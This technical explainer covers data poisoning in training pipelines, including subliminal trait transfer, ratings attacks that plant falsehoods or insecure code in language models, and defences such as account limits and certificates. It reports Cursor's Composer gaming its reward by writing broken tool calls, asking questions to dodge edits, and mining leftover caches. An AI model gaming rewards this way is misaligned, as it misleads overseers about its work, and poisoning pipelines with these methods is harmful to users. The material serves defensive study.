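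p = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ × sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if p is 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images would have a p of 2/22, or about 9%, so SAGE removes only images that are much closer to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones.

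Han and colleagues tried three attacks that each hid 500 poisoned images among the 50,000, so that the model would misclassify one chosen picture. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500. It cut the attacks' success rates from as high as 100% to 5% or less. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training data, and 35% to 51% of what it removed was clean. In the malware example, with the same 1% of poison, about 94% of the withheld files were clean. SAGE also lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5.1 percentage points.

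SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, although the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. It also did less well against four backdoors on CIFAR-10, which had worked about 90% of the time or more before cleaning and still worked 13% to 46% of the time afterwards.

Someone first has to find two poisoned images, which can take far more work than verifying 22. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poison. If 1% of the images are poisoned and a reviewer recognizes 14% of those, the reviewer has to inspect about 1,400 images to find two. The two examples are more likely to come from an investigation after an attack, and SAGE could then help find the rest of the poison.

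The method also depends on which clean images the expert verifies. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed around ten times as many clean images. They didn't test what happens if an image the expert verified as clean is actually poisoned, or if an attacker makes the poisoned images less alike. They tested only images, so we don't know whether the method would work on messages.

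### Labels from another model

The malware experiment shows how much depends on the labeller. In many pipelines the labeller is itself a model, either a large language model with written instructions or an earlier version of the model that the pipeline is training. (User reports, which supply the message filter's labels, have problems of their own.)

Suppose the message company instead labelled each night's messages with last month's filter, which gets 2% of them wrong. Each night 2,000 mislabelled messages would enter the training data, and a full training set would hold 60,000. The stored label is just the word "legitimate", with no record that a model guessed it, so the new filter would learn from a wrong label as it would from a correct one. Random errors would partly cancel out, but models tend to make the same mistake on similar messages, such as every fake invoice in Portuguese, and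 the new filter would learn that mistake as a rule. If last month's filter also labelled the held-out messages, a candidate that let the fake invoices through would score higher than one that blocked them.

Language models often label data well, though subjective tasks are harder for them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews studies in which they matched or beat paid online workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites evidence that language models rely on surface cues when they label hate speech or sarcasm, and that small changes to the instructions can change their labels. Someone who controls the content of the messages being labelled can supply those cues to influence the labels.

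The labelling instructions are another weak point. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that every rewording in effect creates a new annotator. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* describes a replication of 37 social science labelling tasks in which a few rewordings were enough to make any result statistically significant. Those studies are about researchers who want a particular finding, but an intruder who can edit a labelling prompt can manipulate a training set in the same way. Changing one sentence of the prompt could alter thousands of labels while leaving the messages being labelled unchanged. A pipeline should therefore protect the prompt as it protects code, and store with each label the model and prompt version that produced it.

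Human spot checks are better at catching common errors than targeted errors. At a 2% error rate, the company's reviewers would find about eight wrong labels a day, but they would find only about one every 12 days if an attacker caused 20 a night. *Large Language Model Hacking* reports that labelling by models alone does worse than labelling with some human help, so it makes sense for reviewers to check the messages that different labellers disagree on.

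### Traits passed on through generated data

Some pipelines train on text that another model wrote, and this text can pass on that model's traits even when its content is unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. In the usual procedure, as described by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a program deletes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A second copy of the model, the student, then trains on the remaining lists without receiving the instruction about the animal. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Cloud's students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models that Cloud's team had trained to behave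 badly also passed on their bad behaviour through numbers.

A format check can't detect the trait, because it looks at each list separately and each one is valid. The trait lies in slight preferences for certain numbers, spread across the whole data set. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that compared data from teachers with different favourite animals. When each teacher always chose its most likely next token, the data sets were nearly identical and differed only at scattered points. Leaving those points out of training largely stopped the trait from transferring. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the student's internal values.

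Checking that paraphrases keep their meaning can also fail to stop a teacher model's preferences from passing to a student. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano.

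Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. In their tests with open models, transfer was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standard instruction at the start of each conversation. With the same instruction in training and testing, one student model named wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With a different instruction or none, the figure was 13% to 20%. Accidental transfer therefore seems less likely in a pipeline that retrains whole models. It remains a concern for firms that use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect there and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method.

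Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, turned the idea into an attack that also works between different companies' models. They told Google's Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while briefly answering the questions in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Programs then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. After training on the Reagan data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites.

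Another model, given a full description of the attack and its target, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Having a model rewrite every answer worked better, but not reliably. For GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, though some were larger than that.

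The attack needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor does. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data sets, and in smaller tests success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. It is therefore better suited to an attacker who supplies a whole data set than to one who can add only a few records.

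Weckbecker and colleagues tried to find the responsible examples using data attribution, which estimates how much each part of the training data pushed a model towards a given answer. In one model trained to prefer dogs, the tokens with the top 10% of scores produced as strong a preference as the full data set. The scores were much less useful for elephants. In another model, scores for whole examples were hardly better than chance for every animal except dogs. The method also requires the tester to know which preference to look for.

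It is easier to control which model writes the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where generated data comes from and testing the model that wrote it for unwanted behaviour. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student should also help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but Draganov's results show that it can still happen between families.

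### Faults in generated tasks

Models also create training tasks for other models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that trained on 25 times as many generated tasks as its predecessor. For one type of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a software project that has a large set of tests, while keeping the rest of the project working. Composer then has to reimplement the feature and earns a reward if the tests pass, so the test result serves as the label for whether the task was solved.

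Composer found ways around some of these tasks. In one, it found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the cache's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of a program) to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. A shortcut like this gets the same reward as real work if the tests pass, so training encourages the model to look for more leftovers.

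A format check wouldn't detect the fault, because the project is complete, the feature is gone and the tests give a valid result. Building each task only from source files would remove old caches, but many projects can't run without compiled libraries. Cursor used automated monitoring of the model's actions during the tasks to find the problems.

Nobody had attacked Cursor's pipeline, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. If the projects come from public sources, a contributor could add a test that passes only when the code contains a particular security flaw. The pipeline would then reward the model for writing that flaw.

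## Learning from user feedback without being steered by it

Like the message filter, chatbots and coding assistants learn from their users, usually through rewards. A reward is a number that scores one response, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some services ask for the score directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Others infer it from what users do next, such as keeping the suggested code or sending an annoyed follow-up.

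The rule for turning user behaviour into a reward can be very simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion tool on live use, counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab and as rejected if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. Cursor trains its completion tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on accepted and rejected suggestions. It reports that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

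Services rely on users' behaviour because few people give ratings. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, was right 55% of the time using the text alone and 64% of the time when the recordings were added.

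Behaviour is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples. Someone who doesn't press a button may dislike the answer or just be busy. Praise can mislead too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. A pipeline that rewards praise would train the model to break them again.

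Anyone with an account can write training data. Each training example consists of a request, the model's response and a rating. The user supplies the request and the rating, and can largely determine the response by wording the request carefully.

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor's Composer learns from generated tasks and also from the people who use it to write software. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that can take as little as five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Programs collect billions of tokens of these interactions, convert them into rewards and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. The updated model then goes through automatic tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. If it shows no significant loss of quality, Cursor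 releases it and starts collecting again. Jackson and colleagues mention no human approval and no limit on how much one user account can contribute.

Cursor works this quickly partly because training is more reliable when the data come from the version of the model being trained. Data from older versions make training harder and more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving users different versions. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

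Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by writing a broken call. It learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success gets a reward of +1 and failure gets −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. Breaking the call therefore gives a higher average reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

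The other fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward was based on Composer's edits, so a response that only asked a question contained no edit to penalize. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

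Both faults arose without an outsider's involvement, because the model learned to exploit gaps in how Cursor converted user behaviour into rewards. An attacker could exploit the same conversion by acting in ways that reward harmful responses. For example, a group of accounts could keep every edit that contains a certain security flaw and undo the safe ones. Composer's faults affected users in general and could show up in an average such as the edit rate, but a targeted attack would barely change that average.

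Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated tasks, because real users are trying to get work done and react badly when the model cheats. The argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, but it depends on the users being honest.

### What an ordinary account can teach a model

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting a model. It was posting racist abuse in less than a day. Tay picked up language from the people it talked to, but CNN (2016) reported that it would also repeat anything users wrote after the words "repeat after me", so at least some of the abuse involved no learning.

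In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model a falsehood through ratings alone. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives a false statement and sometimes a harmless one, upvotes the false statement whenever it appears, and repeats this many times. After the service trains on the ratings, the model may favour the false statement when other people ask about the subject.

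The researchers trained their models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each response, it compares the model being trained with a fixed copy of the original:

r = log(probability of the response in the new model ÷ its probability in the original)

Training raises r for upvoted responses and lowers it for downvoted ones. If the original model gives the false statement half the time, the new model can at most double that probability, so r can rise to log 2, or about 0.69. If the original gives it 99% of the time, r can rise only to about 0.01, so an upvote barely changes the model. If the original hardly ever gives it, the attacker rarely gets a chance to upvote it. The attack therefore works best when the two responses are about equally likely.

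In the main experiment, the team used Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 rated examples. They poisoned 10% of the examples and took the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses. The false information was about invented animals. The team then had the model choose between a statement that treated an invented animal as real and one that didn't.

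Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. An attacker with privileged access, who could write the model's responses directly into the training data, raised this to 97%. An ordinary user, who could only make requests and rate the responses, raised it to 51%, or to 65% by including the question that other people were likely to ask. General ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after, a drop within the message filter's half-point limit. Scores after the ordinary user's attacks stayed around 60%.

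A model's choice between two ready-made statements is easier to influence than its answers to open questions. When the team asked open questions about the invented animals or fake financial news, the attack had no effect, even with 40% of the examples poisoned and up to 5,000 examples in total. But in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers.

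Insecure code was much easier to plant. The attacker upvoted code that skipped the check on a website's security certificate, which protects a connection from interception. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, coding assistants that learn from their users are more exposed than the experiments with invented animals would indicate.

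The training method probably matters too. The team repeated the experiment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and reported a poisoning rate of 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on the open ones. The 11% is far below the 51% or 65% with KTO, although the team calls the results comparable.

### From 10% of the data to a large service

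One user is unlikely to supply 10% of the ratings on a large service, which would be 100,000 ratings if the service trained on a million. The attack would be far more practical if it needed only a fixed number of ratings, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors.

Hilel and colleagues tested this with fake financial news, such as a false report of a stock market crash. They combined up to 1,000 poisoned examples with up to 10,000 ordinary ones and trained 240 models for each combination. With 10,000 ordinary examples and no poison, the models chose the false headline 32% of the time. According to the first version of the paper, adding 1,000 poisoned examples raised this to 73%. The revised version gives the same 73% for a ratio of one poisoned example to 100 ordinary ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples. These ratios conflict, so it is safer to assume that the 73% required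 poisoning about 9% of the examples. The revised paper also reports a statistically significant effect from 100 poisoned examples, though the effect could be small.

The ordinary examples also made the attack easier. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from them, and they were unrelated to the false headlines. On a real service, many honest users would ask about the stock market and downvote a false report of a crash. An attacker would face less opposition on an obscure subject, such as a small company or a rarely used software library.

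*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false preferences may need a large number of them, and a newer attack that instead reverses a small, carefully chosen set of existing preferences. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) regards a dishonest rater who can change only the labels as the most realistic attacker, and shows how to get the same reward function with fewer reversed labels. But choosing the best labels to reverse probably requires seeing much of the data, and a paid annotator is more likely to have that access than an ordinary user.

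### Why Meta uses clicks only for ranking

Meta had problems with user feedback even without an attacker. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained on human annotators' comparisons of responses. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

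The predictions went wrong in several ways. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. People also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and saying good night, so the model learned to score flattery highly, a problem OpenAI had already seen in ChatGPT. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different mix of positive and negative ratings than others, and a model could predict the rating by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the response. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

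Version 12 of the chatbot showed that a reward can diverge from what users want. On conversations from real users, a reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Win rates for successful versions had usually been between 50% and 65%. On internal conversations, version 12's win rate was 43.7%. In a week-long public test, the number of users barely changed and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for 60%.

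After this failure, and because of the biases, Meta decided to use the behaviour predictions only for ranking responses, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. The pipeline generates several responses to the same message, scores them and adds the best one to the training data if its score is high enough. The predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation contribute to that score. A bad prediction then affects only the choice among a few responses, whereas reinforcement learning would keep pushing the model towards responses with high predictions.

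Nie and colleagues used ranking to improve quality and didn't test it against an attacker. Ranking would give less protection if the candidates already included the attacker's preferred response, and they might well include insecure code. A small bias in the ranking could also grow over many versions.

### Limiting what one account can contribute

An attacker's ratings can look like anyone else's, so a service can't count on recognizing them. It can limit how much of the training data comes from any one account. Meta has a related limit, meant to keep the data varied, under which no single character can supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training. As a security measure, 3% would be far too high, because it would let one account supply 90,000 messages in the message filter's full training set.

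Limiting reports alone would leave the message filter open to a simple attack, because the pipeline treats silence as a label too. A spammer could open an account, send it 250 spam messages a night and never report them, and the pipeline would label them all legitimate. The limit therefore has to cover every message that an account receives, reported or not. The number of accounts an attacker needs is then:

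accounts = poisoned messages wanted ÷ messages allowed per account

The company has to count each account's messages over the full 30 days that they stay in the training data. A limit of one message per account per night still lets each account supply 30 messages to the same training set.

| Messages allowed per account in 30 days | Accounts needed for 250 poisoned messages | Accounts needed for 10% of the training data | Accounts needed to fill the training set |
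|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 9 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 84 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 250 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models, and a spam filter might need more or fewer. If 250 is enough, an attacker limited to three messages per account needs only 84 accounts. The attacker could open that many in an afternoon if each requires only an email address, but would find it much harder if each requires a phone number or a paid subscription. The limit is much more effective against an attack that needs 10% of the data, as in Hilel's main experiment.

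The last column shows the downside for the company. With a limit of three, it needs a million active accounts to collect its usual 3 million messages, and a smaller company would have to accept a looser limit or less data. The company also has to drop the surplus messages completely, because if it ignored only the surplus reports, the pipeline would label correctly reported spam as legitimate.

**Account history.** The company could give more weight to accounts that have reported accurately in the past, but only if someone knows which reports were accurate. The reviewers read 0.4% of messages, so an account that supplies three messages a month would have one checked about every seven years. Agreement with other users is easier to check, but an attacker's accounts can agree with each other, and the first person to report a new kind of scam disagrees with everyone else. The company could also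 give more weight to older accounts, but an attacker can open accounts months in advance.

Eighty-four accounts run by one person may leave traces, such as similar sign-up times, shared internet addresses or reports against the same few senders within minutes of each other. The company could count a suspicious group as one account when applying the limit. This is safer than deleting the group's reports, because genuine customers may also report the same sender at about the same time, for example when a newsletter annoys its subscribers.

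Repeated requests are another possible sign of an attack on a chatbot. Meta's pipeline removes requests that closely resemble each other, to avoid redundant data. This would probably also remove many of the requests in a crude version of Hilel's attack, though an attacker could reword each one.

**Agreement between users.** When a message goes to many people, the company could require reports from several unrelated accounts before labeling it as spam. Meta found little benefit from agreement in ordinary training. A reward model trained only on comparisons where three annotators agreed was right 70.9% of the time on a set of agreed comparisons, compared with 71.0% for one trained on a single random annotator's choices. A company would therefore adopt this rule mainly for security, and the rule would not help with messages sent to one person.

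**Holding feedback back.** Holding messages for a day or more would also give the company time to close fraudulent accounts before it trains on their reports. However, older data can be less useful. When Meta compared training on conversations from its latest version with training on conversations from earlier ones, the newer data produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour, so waiting a week would defeat the purpose of its five-hour cycle. A compromise would be to hold back only ratings from new accounts, though this would do less to slow down an attacker who is willing to wait.

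The message company could use reports from new accounts to choose which messages its reviewers read, and let the reviewers decide the labels. False reports would then waste the reviewers' time but wouldn't enter the training data as labels. The waste could be serious, because an attacker with 84 accounts making three reports each could fill 252 of the 400 places in a day's queue.

Changing the training method is another option, but the evidence for it is weak so far. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* cites experiments in which existing defences gave limited protection against reversed labels. Many of the methods listed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* address random labelling mistakes rather than consistent changes made by an attacker.

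Some pipelines don't need user ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the model's own responses, an attacker has no outside preference labels to poison. This works for mathematics and some programming, where a program can check the answer, although Composer's use of leftover files showed that such checks also have gaps. It wouldn't work for the message filter, because often only the recipient knows whether a message was wanted.

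## Limiting what many small retraining steps can add up to

Account limits reduce the share of each night's data that an attacker supplies, but the attacker can submit more data every night. If a pipeline compares each new version of the model only with the previous one, many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering an alert.

Suppose the message filter catches 95% of spam, and the company adds an alarm for any night on which that rate falls by 1% or more of its previous value. An attacker's poisoning lowers the rate by 0.5% of its previous value each night, so the alarm never goes off. After 30 nights, the filter catches about 86% (0.995^30) of the spam it used to catch. Its catch rate has fallen from 95% to about 82%, so more than three times as much spam reaches users. The existing release rule wouldn't help, because it allows accuracy to drop by half a percentage point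 every night, which could add up to 15 points in a month.

### A fixed reference, and how it ages

The loss shows up quickly against a fixed reference. Suppose the company's reviewers have checked 4,000 messages, half of them spam, and the original filter catches 1,900 of the 2,000 spam messages. By the third night of the attack, the filter catches about 1,872, already more than 1% below the original figure. By the thirtieth, it catches about 1,635. The test messages must stay fixed along with the original score, because an attacker could influence new messages.

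Spam changes, though, so a fixed set gradually stops representing what users receive. A filter that adapts to new scams may do worse on old ones and still serve its users better. If natural drift lowers the score on the old messages by 0.1% a night, the score will be 5% below the original after 52 nights, even without an attack. The company can then loosen the alarm, which lets an attacker lower the score further without triggering it, or update the reference set, which takes the reviewers ten days.

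Keeping a copy of the original filter helps the company tell ageing from an attack. The company can run the copy and the current version on recent messages that reviewers have checked. If spam has changed naturally, the current version should do better because it has trained on newer spam. If the old copy does better, recent training has probably done harm, whether through poisoning or an ordinary fault. Like the accuracy test, this comparison can miss a backdoor or an attack on one newsletter.

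### How far an attacker can move a running average

For one simple kind of model, we can calculate exactly how much small retraining steps add up to. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that looks for attacks on web servers. It represents each request as a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. The detector accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius r of the centre, which is the average of the training points. Each accepted point joins the training data and shifts the centre slightly.

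The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful request that lies outside this boundary. The most efficient method is to send points right at the boundary, in the direction of the harmful request. The detector accepts each one and the centre moves towards it. The boundary moves too, so the next point can lie a little further out.

If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it accepts, the first attack point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the total shift in radii is

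1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each point has less effect than the one before. If the detector instead keeps only n points and drops one whenever another arrives, each attack point moves the centre by about r/n, and the total shift is about i/n radii.

The second formula holds on average if the detector drops a random point. Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but it is somewhat worse for the defender. The first points dropped are all clean ones from around the original centre, so removing them pushes the centre further towards the attacker. The shift is then about (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 for up to n attack points. The table shows roughly how many points an attacker needs when n is 1,000.

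| Shift wanted | Detector keeps every point | Detector drops a random point | Detector drops the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 radii | 6,400 | 2,000 | 1,160 |

Keeping every data point makes large shifts much harder but barely affects small ones, and small ones may be enough. Kloft and Laskov compared 2,950 recorded web requests with 20 kinds of attack and found that the harmful requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the detector's boundary. An attacker needed at most about 88 requests, 35% of the 250 used to train the detector, to shift the boundary far enough, even when each new request replaced the most similar stored one, which seems safer because it keeps the data varied.

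These calculations assume a strong attacker who supplies all the new data, knows the training data, can follow every movement of the centre and can create a request for any chosen point. In practice, many points don't correspond to a valid request, and the simulated attacks moved the centre at about half the predicted speed.

### Why the attacker's share matters

Honest users also send requests, and these pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of new data and D the distance, in radii, that the centre has moved. On average, each new point adds ν/n to D through the attacker's pushing and subtracts (1 − ν)D/n through the pull of honest data. The centre stops moving when the two are equal, which happens at

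D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 0.18 radii takes about 15% of the data, and a shift of two radii takes two-thirds. Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on an exploit for which it predicted a threshold of 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Limits on accounts can thus restrain slow attacks as well as fast ones.

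The formula assumes that honest data don't change over time and that the detector keeps accepting them. The second assumption can fail during an attack. Once the boundary has moved, the detector rejects honest requests that fall outside it, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore stop the learning and restore a safe version if false alarms pass a limit, which was 0.5% of honest requests in their test. They suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and measuring the false-alarm rate before training on the data. However, the detector can't adapt during that period.

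The formula also describes only shifts in an average, so it offers no protection against backdoors that need only a fixed number of poisoned examples, like those Souly and colleagues studied.

### What a certificate guarantees

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate certificates for models more complicated than an average. A certificate is a proven upper bound on the harm that any attacker can do within stated rules. Earlier certificates assumed that the attacker poisons a data set once, before training starts. In this paper, the attacker sees the model after every update and can choose the next poisoned example accordingly.

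Each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and otherwise from clean data whose statistics never change. The certificate limits the long-run average of the loss L(θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ performs. To calculate it, one picks a function λ that assigns a number to every possible model. The certificate is the largest value, over all models and all poisoned examples the rules permit, of

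L(θ) + (expected λ of the next model) − λ(θ)

Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average of this expression equals the average loss. The average loss therefore can't exceed the expression's largest value. Any λ gives a valid limit, but a badly chosen one makes the limit needlessly high. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions because a computer can search them efficiently.

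The researchers tested linear classifiers that tell two kinds of image apart, such as the digits 1 and 7. Each image was represented by 30 numbers, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Three kinds of attack did less damage than the certified maximum. The researchers also certified a linear model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness. The certificates varied with training settings, such as the size of each update, so a developer can use them to choose safer settings. However, smaller updates also make a model slower to adapt to real changes.

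A certificate can be correct but too loose to be useful. The loss in these experiments is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a certificate of 0.2 guarantees an average error rate of at most 20%, while a certificate of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the error rate. A developer can judge how loose a certificate is by running the strongest known attack, since the true worst case lies between the damage that attack does and the certificate.

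Even a tight certificate on average error could allow serious failures in the message company's filter. Failing completely on one night in 30 would raise the average error rate by only about 3.3 percentage points, and blocking one rival's newsletters would raise it even less. The certificates also assume that clean data doesn't change over time, which isn't true of spam. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, so their certificates don't yet cover chatbots or coding models.

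### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

A few examples can change some learned rules much more than they would change an average. The firewall in *WAPP* learns which characters normally appear in each field of a web form and blocks requests that contain others. On a practice website, rules learned from 990 legitimate logins blocked all ten test attacks. When poison made up 0.2% of the training data, or about two requests, 17% of the attacks got through on average. At 0.5%, or about five requests, half got through, and at 1% they all did. The unfiltered learner is this sensitive because it permits characters even if they are rare in the training data.

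The proposed defence is a trust filter with seven checks. It discards requests that the existing firewall flagged or that the server answered with an error. It requires at least 50 requests from 50 internet addresses, spread over 12 hours, and can limit the number of requests from each address. It permits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of a field's values.

On a test set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, 8 of the 11 rules learned without the filter accepted at least one attack, and 35% of attacks got through. With all seven checks, 11% of rules accepted at least one attack, and 9% of attacks got through. *WAPP* combines the two measures into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method. The 90% character rule contributed most to the improvement.

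The same rule made the firewall hard to use. The default version, which omits the limit per address, let no attacks through in the login test but blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On another site, it blocked every legitimate comment in the test. It would block a comment such as "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and the exclamation mark.

Lowering the minimum from 90% to 10% solved the problem in a test with 43 usernames, and the rules still blocked all 13 real attacks. But a 10% minimum would not stop a slow poisoning attack that the 90% minimum stopped in a separate test. The simulated attacker used 60 addresses to spread poisoned requests over more than 12 hours, and got a chosen character into as many as half of a field's values.

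The experiments also cover only single rounds of learning. The filter checks each batch of traffic without comparing it to an older baseline, so it can't detect shifts in traffic from one month to the next.

### Drift alarms under poisoning

A pipeline might instead rely on a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when the pattern of a model's errors changes. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested such detectors with five models that learn continuously from the network traffic of internet-connected devices. They poisoned the training records by either flipping labels or adding random noise to values. The main results cover poisoning rates of 0%, 40% and 100%, and the two nonzero rates are far above what a slow attack would use.

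The alarms were a poor guide to poisoning. One model, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, set off 13 alarms without any poison and the same number when 40% of the labels were false. Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records. None did in the label-flipping tests. When 40% of the records contained noise, only one of another model's 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record. About ten would have done so if the alarms had gone off at random, so the matching may be unreliable. The alarm counts are better evidence, but the researchers leave repeated runs to future work.

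They also tested a defence called adversarial training, which adds extra examples altered in the same way as the attacker's. Its effect on one model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, depended heavily on the amount of poison:

| Labels flipped | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.911 | 0.124 |
| 40% | 0.391 | 0.191 |
| 100% | 0.049 | 0.904 |

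This is probably because, with two classes, flipping a wrong label corrects it, but flipping a correct one adds an error. The defence therefore helped this model only when every original label was wrong.

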